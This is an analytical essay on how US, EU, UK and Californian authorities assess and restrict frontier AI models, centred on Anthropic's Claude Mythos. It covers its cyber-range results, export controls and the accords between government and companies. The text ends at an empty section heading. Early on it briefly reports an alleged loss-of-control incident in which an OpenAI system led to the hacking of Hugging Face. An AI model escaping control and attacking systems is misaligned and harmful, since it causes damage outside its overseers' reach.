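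Lewis's claim that AI had no record of real harm has also become harder to defend. By October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission was reportedly investigating OpenAI over a loss of control that led to the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to a Cato Institute article. That case shows that AI systems can cause damage outside a test, though not that criminals can do the same with a model sold to the public.

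Lewis is still right to ask for evidence, which officials can get from an uplift study without waiting for a disaster. But if they wouldn't count any result as a sign that the model is safe, they are repeating the argument about the monasteries.

### Power without published rules

The same Cato article also argues that the US president and his officials can declare a model dangerous and take it off the market without meeting published criteria, explaining their reasons or offering an appeal. A president could use this power against a company because he dislikes its politics or considers its model "too woke".

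Suppose Alder, the invented model from earlier, has a rival called Birch, and both are equally good at breaking into networks. Alder's developer has criticised the president, and officials restrict only Alder. They are right that Alder is dangerous, so a more accurate test wouldn't help its developer. A published threshold would help, because the developer could point out that Birch had crossed it too.

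Officials may not need to use the power to make companies comply. Cato warns of "jawboning", in which the government pressures companies into supposedly voluntary agreements by threatening them with something worse. Its article responds to comments by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force. Michael told The Information, in *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, that the government could use export controls and other executive powers against uncooperative AI companies. According to Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, he defended the controls by pointing to past limits on exporting encryption. He also said that Anthropic came under export controls within two hours of refusing to withdraw a model that the government knew had been jailbroken.

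*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported a similar account at the time from a senior official, who said the company's reaction to the government's concerns led to the controls. If that is right, a more obliging company might have kept an equally capable model on sale. A government may have good reason to treat a careless company more strictly, but without published rules, outsiders can't tell whether it is responding to carelessness or to disobedience.

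The government gave more justification for the June controls than the "little to no justification" Cato describes. According to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic citing a 2018 law and the risk that foreign military intelligence services would use the models. But other developers can't learn from a letter to one company what they must do to avoid the same treatment. Hendrix (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, took the episode as further evidence that AI companies and the public need a more stable system of regulation.

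Cato also says that a company can't challenge such decisions in court because the government needn't publish its reasons. A related dispute suggests that courts can provide some protection. In March 2026 the government labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which allowed the government to stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products. The label concerned Anthropic's reliability as a supplier rather than its models' skill at hacking. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and had spoken publicly about its concerns.

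In August a federal judge in California called the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The following month a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under another law (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) gives the case against the charge of retaliation, attributing the label to the company's refusal of contract terms rather than its speech.

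*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the appeals court split two to one. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The majority still found a risk, partly because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Like the missile estimates, this finding relied heavily on what someone could do.

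Court review can also come too late. The California case took about five months, while the June export controls lasted less than three weeks. A lawsuit of that length over the controls would have ended long after customers regained access.

### What needs to stay secret

The government has good reasons to keep some details of its assessments secret. If testers publish their tasks, developers can train models on them and raise the scores. If they publish a working jailbreak, they give attackers instructions. And if an assessment uses intelligence about foreign hackers, publishing the details may expose the source. Dulles had the same concern when he testified about Soviet missile tests.

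The government could keep the test tasks and the jailbreak secret and still publish which skills it tests, what result leads to a restriction and whether a model reached it. An independent reviewer with a security clearance could examine the secret material. Developers might aim to score just below a published threshold, so testers would need to change the tasks regularly.

Officials also sometimes need to act quickly, and no list of criteria will cover every new danger. This may justify a temporary restriction before the government has published its reasons, but it doesn't justify withholding those reasons after the emergency or denying the company an appeal.

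## How an assessment can bind a developer

An official finding that a model is dangerous restricts a developer only if a law attaches a consequence to it or the developer fears what the government will do next. The United States has built its most elaborate testing process around an order that carries no penalty. It imposed its toughest restriction under a law that doesn't require any testing. The European Union ties developers' duties to findings more directly.

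### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gives several departments 60 days to create a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models. They must also set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. Read strictly, that phrase refers to setting the threshold, but the National Law Review takes it to mean that the director also decides which models pass it. Either way, an intelligence agency has the main say, and the departments only have to consult NIST, which houses CAISI.

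The order also calls for the departments to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask the government whether a model qualifies as a covered frontier model, give officials early access, and work with them to choose trusted partners, the organisations that get the model before the public.

The government's early access can last up to 30 days, which the order counts back from the planned release to "other trusted partners", as TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reported. Much of the press got this timing wrong. Gold (2026), in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, described a review 30 days before release, and Mondaq's *License To Model* wrote "before public release". Suppose a developer plans to give a model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. The government could have it from 1 September.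 If the 30 days ran back from the public release, the government might not see the model until 2 October, a day after the partners got it.

The order doesn't make the developer wait for approval, and it sets no consequence for a model that turns out to be dangerous. Section 3(c) says that section 3 does not authorize a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. The National Law Review calls this an "explicit prohibition" on licensing, which goes further than the text. Officials can't base a licence on section 3, but they can still use another law, because section 5 preserves the powers Congress has already given departments. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic.

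Trump gave up little by including section 3(c). As Just Security points out, he couldn't lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute authorizing it, and the order doesn't invoke one.

A developer that disagrees with the NSA has little recourse under the order, which creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. The developer may not know in advance whether its model will qualify, because the criteria are classified. The law firm Ropes & Gray says foreign developers may hesitate to give a model to an American intelligence agency.

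The same firm expects a voluntary framework could become a standard that companies can't easily ignore. Suppose the developer of Alder, the invented model, skips the review while the developer of its rival Birch takes part. If criminals later use Alder to rob a bank, the bank's lawyers will ask why Alder's developer refused a test that its competitor accepted. A court might treat that refusal as evidence of carelessness, even though the order didn't require the test.

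Some critics think the framework already works as a licence. In August, after the administration had reportedly finished the framework without publishing it, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called it "voluntary" in name only. Conner (2026) also used the term "de facto" licensing in *The Many Open Questions*. That description is fair if the government punishes companies that refuse. The order doesn't provide for punishment, so any evidence of it has to come from what officials did to Anthropic and asked of OpenAI.

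### Export control by letter

US law requires a licence from the Commerce Department to send certain goods, software and technology abroad. An exporter normally checks a published list to see whether its product needs one. But the department's Bureau of Industry and Security can also notify a single company that a particular product needs a licence, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. According to Mondaq's *License To Model*, the bureau sent such letters to the chip maker Nvidia about exports to China. A company that receives such a letter can apply for a licence, but wilfully exporting without one is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

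On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter of this kind to Anthropic. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* that Anthropic needed a licence to provide its Fable and Mythos models to any foreign person anywhere. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

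The letter applied inside the United States because of the deemed export rule. If an American company shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in its California office, US law treats this as an export to Canada. The rule makes sense for secrets that a person can memorize and take home, but it is hard to apply to a service with a huge number of users. For example, an American company might have built the model into a sales tool that its foreign staff use without knowing which model it runs on. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone. The controls lasted until 30 June.

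In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said the Biden administration generally exempted emerging technologies from the deemed export rule because it worried about the effect on American business. The Trump administration, which had promised lighter regulation, applied the rule to Anthropic's employees.

Lutnick's letter relied on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

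Mayer Brown raises several doubts about whether these provisions fit an AI model. One concerns the law's definition of "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. A chip's blueprint clearly qualifies because a factory needs it to make the chip. The letter didn't say what item Fable or Mythos was necessary for. A January 2025 Biden administration rule did cover AI models, but it controlled their weights (the trained parameters), which someone can copy and take abroad. The Trump administration had chosen not to enforce that rule.

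Remote access is an even harder problem for the government. When a user in Toronto sends a question to a model in Virginia, the answer crosses the border but the model's weights don't. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had told companies that using software remotely isn't an export. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the bureau power over remote access. The bill is some evidence that the bureau didn't already have that power, although legislators sometimes pass laws to remove doubt about an existing one.

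The regulation on military intelligence services also names particular countries, while the letter covered all foreigners. In a Mondaq article, Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

Courts may never settle these questions. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The 2018 Act makes such a case difficult because it exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger has to show that the department acted outside its legal authority or violated the Constitution, and showing that its evidence was poor isn't enough.

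This weakness in court review matters because neither legal provision requires a capability evaluation. Officials have to judge that a technology is essential to national security or that the risk of diversion is unacceptable, but they don't have to run a test, compare the model with others or publish a threshold, so an inflated claim could have the same legal effect as a careful finding. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the decision on Fable followed a jailbreak report rather than any formal testing, and that the government used export law for something it wasn't designed to do.

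The department could use the same powers more predictably by publishing a rule instead of sending private letters. Mayer Brown suggests that it identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control based on them in an existing temporary category for new technologies. Every developer could then check its own models against the same criteria. The department would still have to persuade a court that a model counts as technology.

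### Requests and threats

The government can also simply ask a developer to limit a release. In late June the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Business Standard's *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lutnick also discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted the relevant agencies to test and approve it before a wider release.

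According to Gold's source, OpenAI and the administration both considered GPT-5.6's capabilities "on par" with those of Mythos. Officials asked for a restriction because of this comparison, before they had the threshold that was supposed to support such decisions. The government couldn't yet have designated GPT-5.6 a covered frontier model in the way the order intended, because the deadline for the classified testing process was still more than a month away.

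OpenAI agreed but said publicly that this kind of access process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks. In a memo reported by The Information, Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". According to TechCentral, he wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers". His objection is consistent with the order, which provides for developers and officials to choose partners together and doesn't mention approval of each customer.

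OpenAI had no legal duty to comply, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Suppose a limited release would cost a developer $100 million in lost sales, and export controls would cost it $500 million. A developer that cares only about money should accept the request if it thinks refusing brings more than a 20 per cent chance of controls (100/500). The government doesn't need to carry out the threat, or even state it. OpenAI may also have had other reasons to agree. It said a short restriction was the best path to a wider release in the coming weeks, and it may have shared some of the government's concern about safety.

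In October, Emil Michael of the Pentagon said explicitly that uncooperative AI companies could face export controls. According to Stan, a White House official had already named the controls as one possible penalty, and Michael spoke the day after the first full meeting of the Super Intelligence Force. As one of its vice chairs, he oversees the government's relations with AI companies and how they report incidents. Developers therefore have good reason to take the threat seriously, although the Commerce Department, not the Pentagon, issues export controls.

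Michael's example was Anthropic's refusal to withdraw a jailbroken model. Infobae's *El Pentágono dará a conocer qué leyes rigen a los laboratorios* (2026) notes that his account had no independent confirmation. His account also omits that, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*, Anthropic had shown the government the model before release and worked with officials to reduce the risks. If that is correct, taking part in an early review doesn't protect a company that later disagrees with the government.

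Michael thinks existing laws are "more than sufficient" to control AI companies. Infobae reports that he bases this on his own reading and on what Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told him. On 4 November he promised that within a week or two the task force would list the laws that apply to these companies. In Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*, he warned that otherwise "535 legislators" might write a rule that kills the industry. The list would help companies understand which powers the government has. It would help them less with the question Anthropic and OpenAI faced in June, unless it also covered what capability or conduct leads officials to use those powers.

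### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a short document on AI safety. Most reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* gives its title as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The two names appear to refer to the same document, since reports using either name list the same commitments.

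Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will check it again. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding.

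The accord gives government testers no role. The company chooses its own auditor, who assesses whether the controls work, not how dangerous the model is. An auditor could truthfully report that a company's monitoring is excellent and has found the model to be very dangerous. The accord sets no capability level at which the company must delay a release.

The joint commitment may still have some legal effect. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* points out that the FTC might act against a company that breaks a public promise. The auditors' reports could also help a court decide whether an accident resulted from recklessness or from a problem nobody could have foreseen. But the article criticizes the commitment for not specifying when the government may intervene, on what grounds and with what tools. A company that keeps all four promises can still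 receive a letter like the one Anthropic received.

Officials may yet add legal duties. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the task force's reported charter includes the question of whether AI companies should have to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. The task force has 120 days to report to the president. The Justice Department has also set up a group to coordinate its criminal and civil AI cases. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the group's tasks include guidance on how prosecutors should evaluate companies' compliance measures. Prosecutors act against unlawful conduct, so a finding that a model can hack wouldn't by itself give them a case.

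### Designation in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets out in advance which rules follow from an official finding about a model. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities or reach could cause serious harm across the EU. Under Article 51, a model enters this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if the developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. A model also enters the class if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact, even if the developer used less computing.

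A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. If Alder has 300 billion parameters and trained on 20 trillion tokens, it used 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, so the presumption applies. If Birch has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, it used about 6.3 × 10²⁴ and falls below the threshold, although it is just as good at breaking into networks. The Commission would have to designate Birch individually.

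The factors that Annex XIII tells the Commission to consider include test results and the model's autonomy, but also its size, training data and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use it. A designation therefore doesn't always mean that officials have found a dangerous skill. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an article by the law firm CMS, adds that the Commission can apparently designate a model that it hasn't evaluated.

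The Commission can start the designation process on its own or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel has to give reasons for its alert, but it can't designate a model itself. Separating the scientific warning from the legal decision could help outsiders see where the two differ.

Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the high-impact condition or learning that its model will meet it. It can then argue that its model is an exception and doesn't pose a systemic risk. If the Commission designates the model by its own decision, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new and detailed reasons. It can also challenge the decision in the EU's courts. Six months is a long time in this industry, so a developer that thinks the Commission exaggerated the danger would probably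 do better to go to court at once.

Once a model is in the class, Article 55 requires its developer to evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to reduce the risks found. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, but it doesn't need the Commission's permission to release the model. The EU's code of practice adds requirements for companies that sign it, as Anthropic has. According to CMS, they must complete a full risk assessment two weeks before release and may release the model only if they themselves judge the risk acceptable.

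The Commission has stronger powers after release. If its own evaluation raises serious and substantiated concerns, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk. The Act also allows it to ask the developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Although the Act calls these requests, a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines only since 2 August 2026, so its record of doing so is short.

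### Advice in Britain and reporting in California

The UK's AI Security Institute can't block a model, so its findings affect a developer only through other people, such as customers who read its reports or ministers who propose a law. An exaggerated finding could damage a company's reputation, but it wouldn't take the company's product off the market.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, doesn't depend on an official capability finding either. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. In the example above, neither Alder nor Birch would fall under the law, however good they were at hacking.

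California requires a large developer to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. CMS notes that the developer can release a model it considers dangerous if it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards as part of the decision. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for a company that earns billions.

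California's SB 53 is partly meant to produce evidence for later rules. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. They report that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. This approach reduces the damage an official's inflated claim can do, but it leaves the state relying heavily on developers, who may understate a danger.

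The routes differ most in how much evidence the government needs before it acts and in what a developer can do about a mistake:

| Route | Assessor | Trigger | Consequence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | NSA director | Cyber capabilities above a classified threshold | Voluntary early access for the government and joint choice of trusted partners | None under the order |
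| US export-control letter | Commerce Department | Technology essential to national security, or unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Licence needed for foreign users, with criminal penalties for wilful violations | Licence application, or a lawsuit on narrow grounds |
| US request to OpenAI | White House offices, with no published test | Judgement that GPT-5.6 matched Mythos | Release to approved partners only | None, though the company could legally refuse |
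| September 2026 accord | The company and an auditor it chooses | Training or releasing a frontier model | Promised controls and audits, with possible FTC action if the company breaks its word | Defence against any FTC case |
| EU AI Act | European Commission, with alerts from a scientific panel | More than 10²⁵ training calculations, or designation under Annex XIII | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports, with fines and possible withdrawal | Arguments at notification, reassessment after six months, EU courts |
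| UK AISI | The institute | Agreement with the developer | Advice and published findings | Nothing binding to appeal |
| California SB 53 | The developer, with checks by the state | More than 10²⁶ training calculations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Published plans and incident reports, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | Defence in court if the state seeks a fine |

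## What was measured and what was said about Claude Mythos

The executive order of June 2026 grew out of official alarm about one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The White House was already working on AI policy but sped up because of Mythos, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). The president signed the order eight weeks after Anthropic announced the model, and some of the best public evidence about Mythos appeared after he had signed.

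### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model had found nearly all of them without human guidance. Anthropic concluded that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws. It also predicted that other developers would soon have similar models, and warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

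Outsiders could check only a small part of this. Anthropic described three examples that programmers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The third was a chain of flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers.

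For many other flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from a document. When the company later releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed since April. But a hash doesn't show whether the flaw is real or how serious it is. Anthropic had a good reason to hold back the details, but readers in April had to trust its claim of "thousands" of flaws.

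Anthropic also published scores on CyberGym, a test in which a model is given descriptions of 1,507 old flaws and must crash the affected programs. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports a score of 83.1 per cent for Mythos and 66.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) later used 74 per cent for Opus 4.6, based on a note in a more recent Anthropic document. If the Mythos score still stands, the earlier Opus 4.6 figure overstated Mythos's lead, which is about 9 percentage points rather than 16.5.

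### UK AISI's tests

The AI Security Institute tested Mythos on expert-level capture-the-flag puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, and it succeeded 73 per cent of the time. The institute also tested the model on a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network that it had to take over completely. The attack has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours.

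Mythos was the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It couldn't finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. But it got stuck on the range's ordinary computers, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

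Ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose the attempts are independent. If a model's true success rate were 6.7 per cent, it would succeed three or more times in only 2.5 per cent of such tests. If the rate were 65 per cent, it would succeed three or fewer times in only 2.5 per cent of them. So 3 successes in 10 are compatible with any true rate from about 7 to 65 per cent. The same calculation gives these ranges for the other results:

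| Model | Cyber range | Attempts completed | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Mythos, version reported in April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos, version reported in May | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Mythos, version reported in May | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

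The rise from three successes in ten attempts to six in ten a month later is not enough to show that the model's success rate doubled. If nine successes fell at random among 20 attempts, one of the two groups of ten would get six or more about 37 per cent of the time. The newer version probably was better, because it also finished a range that no earlier model had finished. The average number of steps completed is better evidence that Mythos beats Opus 4.6 than the three completed attacks, because it also counts progress in attempts that failed.

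The most important limits are that the ranges had no active defenders, lacked security tools that real networks often have, and had no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. Mythos also started with access to the network, which a real attacker has to gain first. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems by itself once it had access, but couldn't say for sure whether Mythos could attack well-defended ones.

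Alarms could greatly reduce the success rate. Suppose each of the 32 steps has a 5 per cent chance of setting off an alarm that ends the attack. The chance of avoiding every alarm is 0.95³², or about 19 per cent, so a success rate of 30 per cent would fall to about 6 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance per step, it would fall to about 22 per cent. We can't tell from the tests which figure is closer to the truth, and a model told to avoid alarms might do better than either.

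The April report also understated the model in one respect. Epoch explains that some early tests used a weaker version of Mythos than the one Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April. UK AISI's first results also came from an earlier version, so the companies in Anthropic's programme already had a more capable model than the one officially assessed. Both versions might have done better with more compute, since performance was still rising at the institute's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

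The institute also estimates the length of the longest cyber tasks that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability. In February it thought this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. But only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all six every time. The institute could tell that Mythos had beaten the trend, but not by how much, and it didn't know whether a faster trend had begun.

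### What US officials said

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to a meeting on the day of Anthropic's announcement. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), they wanted the banks to know about possible risks from Mythos and similar models and to take precautions. UK AISI hadn't yet published its results, but officials needed less evidence to ask banks to check their defences than to restrict a model, because asking is much less burdensome.

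A week later Bessent went further. Bloomberg's *Bessent calls Anthropic’s Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (2026) quotes him calling Mythos "a step function change in abilities". He compared progress in AI to going from "x to the 10th power to x to the 12th", which taken literally is an increase by a factor of x², or a hundredfold if x is 10. UK AISI's average on a cyber range rose from 16 steps to 22. This doesn't prove him wrong, because steps aren't a direct measure of ability, but he gave no measure of his own.

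Bessent argued that China would find it very difficult to catch up, although he put the American lead at only three to six months. He was boasting about an American model more than warning people about it. Officials can exaggerate a model's capability out of national pride, so threat inflation is only part of the problem.

Other officials disagreed about how much had changed. On 14 May Paul Lyons, a senior Pentagon official for cyber policy, called Mythos "a watershed moment" and predicted "revolutionary warfare", MeriTalk's *Federal Officials* reported. An attack on an undefended, simulated company network can't support a claim that broad. At the same event Nick Polk, who works on federal cyber security at the White House budget office, said the government was still working out what such models could do. He also pointed out that an attacker first has to get into the network, a step UK AISI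 had left out of its tests.

White House science adviser Michael Kratsios made the claims closest to the published evidence. In Milken Institute's *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director* (2026), he said Mythos was "very good at identifying cyber vulnerabilities" and that GPT-5.5 had good cyber skills too. He presented this partly as an opportunity to repair government systems. The Pentagon's cyber policy chief also saw a "huge opportunity", according to DefenseScoop's *Amid concerns sparked by Mythos, the Pentagon’s cyber policy chief*.

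Some officials may have seen results they could not make public, and those results could justify stronger language than the public evidence does. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that the NSA and CAISI had access to Mythos by late April, though the US agency responsible for protecting civilian networks did not.

### From drug approval to a voluntary order

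On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the government was considering an order that would require future models to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" before developers released them. Bloomberg reported the remark in *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new medicine.

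The White House retreated that evening. Chief of Staff Susie Wiles wrote on X that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Bloomberg's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026). The next version of the order was voluntary for developers. Tech Policy Press reports that Trump still cancelled it an hour before he was due to sign it, because it might slow innovation.

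Trump signed a similar order on 2 June. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost*, the main change was that the government's early access to a model fell from 90 days to 30. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called the order a marked change from Trump's largely hands-off approach to AI, while Insurance Journal called the order itself hands-off in its headline. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the order did more than Trump had done before and much less than Hassett had proposed.

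Bailey (2026), in *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready*, objects to the comparison with medicines because the FDA regulates stable, well-understood products. In UK AISI's tests, for example, two versions of Mythos had the same name, but the newer one finished a range that the older one couldn't. A regulator that had approved the older version would have had to decide whether that approval covered the newer one.

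Proving a model safe is also much harder than showing it is dangerous. Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts at The Last Ones, yet its true success rate could still be as high as 31 per cent. Testers would need about 370 failures in a row to bring that upper limit below 1 per cent, and even then they would have ruled out only one kind of attack.

The alarm over Mythos affected the timing of the order more than its strength. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Wiles, who usually stayed out of day-to-day AI policy, was receptive to Bessent's worries about banks. E&E News reports that Bessent was privately alarmed by the slow pace. But the technology companies' opposition and the president's worry about innovation worked against a stronger order.

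The agencies also had their own interests. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes a Washington Post report about a proposal from the Office of the National Cyber Director for a large model-testing centre under the head of US intelligence. Commerce Department officials opposed it. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the aim was to use the issue to create "a permanent new infrastructure in Washington", though his suspicion isn't evidence about what Mythos could do.

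### Could older models have done the same?

Some sceptics argued that Mythos's published discoveries were less remarkable than they looked. Epoch reports a claim by the startup AISLE that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. If so, attackers already had some of the capability Anthropic was withholding.

But recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it in a whole program. If a program has 10,000 parts and one contains a serious flaw, a small model that flags that part but also flags 2 per cent of the sound ones will produce about 200 false alarms, which someone then has to check. AISLE's result would be much stronger evidence against Anthropic if the small models could also search a whole program and find the real flaw without raising so many false alarms.

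The curl project provides a better test of how well Mythos finds flaws. Its programmers had reportedly already searched their widely used code library with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Those tools had apparently found nearly everything that Mythos could, though there may have been little left to find, since curl is among the most heavily checked software in the world.

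By contrast, Bailey reports that Mozilla's Firefox browser team, using Mythos, fixed more security bugs in April than in the previous 15 months combined. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

These repairs confirm that the model was useful, but don't show how much better it was than its predecessors. Mozilla's developers had also built software to guide the model. Epoch found a similar increase across 21 organisations, whose recorded serious flaws were 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos. If an older model finds flaws in proportion to spending, spending 3.6 times as much on it would produce the same increase as in May.

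The evidence of a large advance is stronger for exploitation, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which measure this skill, and estimated that Mythos was 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). It estimated that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some of the benchmarks come from AI companies, including Anthropic, but Mythos also made large gains on UK AISI's cyber ranges.

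Anthropic says exploitation was its main concern. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that Mythos could combine flaws into complete attacks, and that this was one of the company's main reasons for limiting access. The attempts to reproduce Mythos's discoveries with other models therefore didn't address exploitation, the part of Anthropic's case with the best evidence.

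The figure of "thousands" of serious flaws might be too high, even if the total number of flaws is right. XBOW, a security company that tested Mythos, found it extremely powerful at checking source code but said the model tended to overstate the practical importance of its findings. The head of Project Glasswing later described the severity of the partners' findings as "estimated".

### How much danger Mythos added

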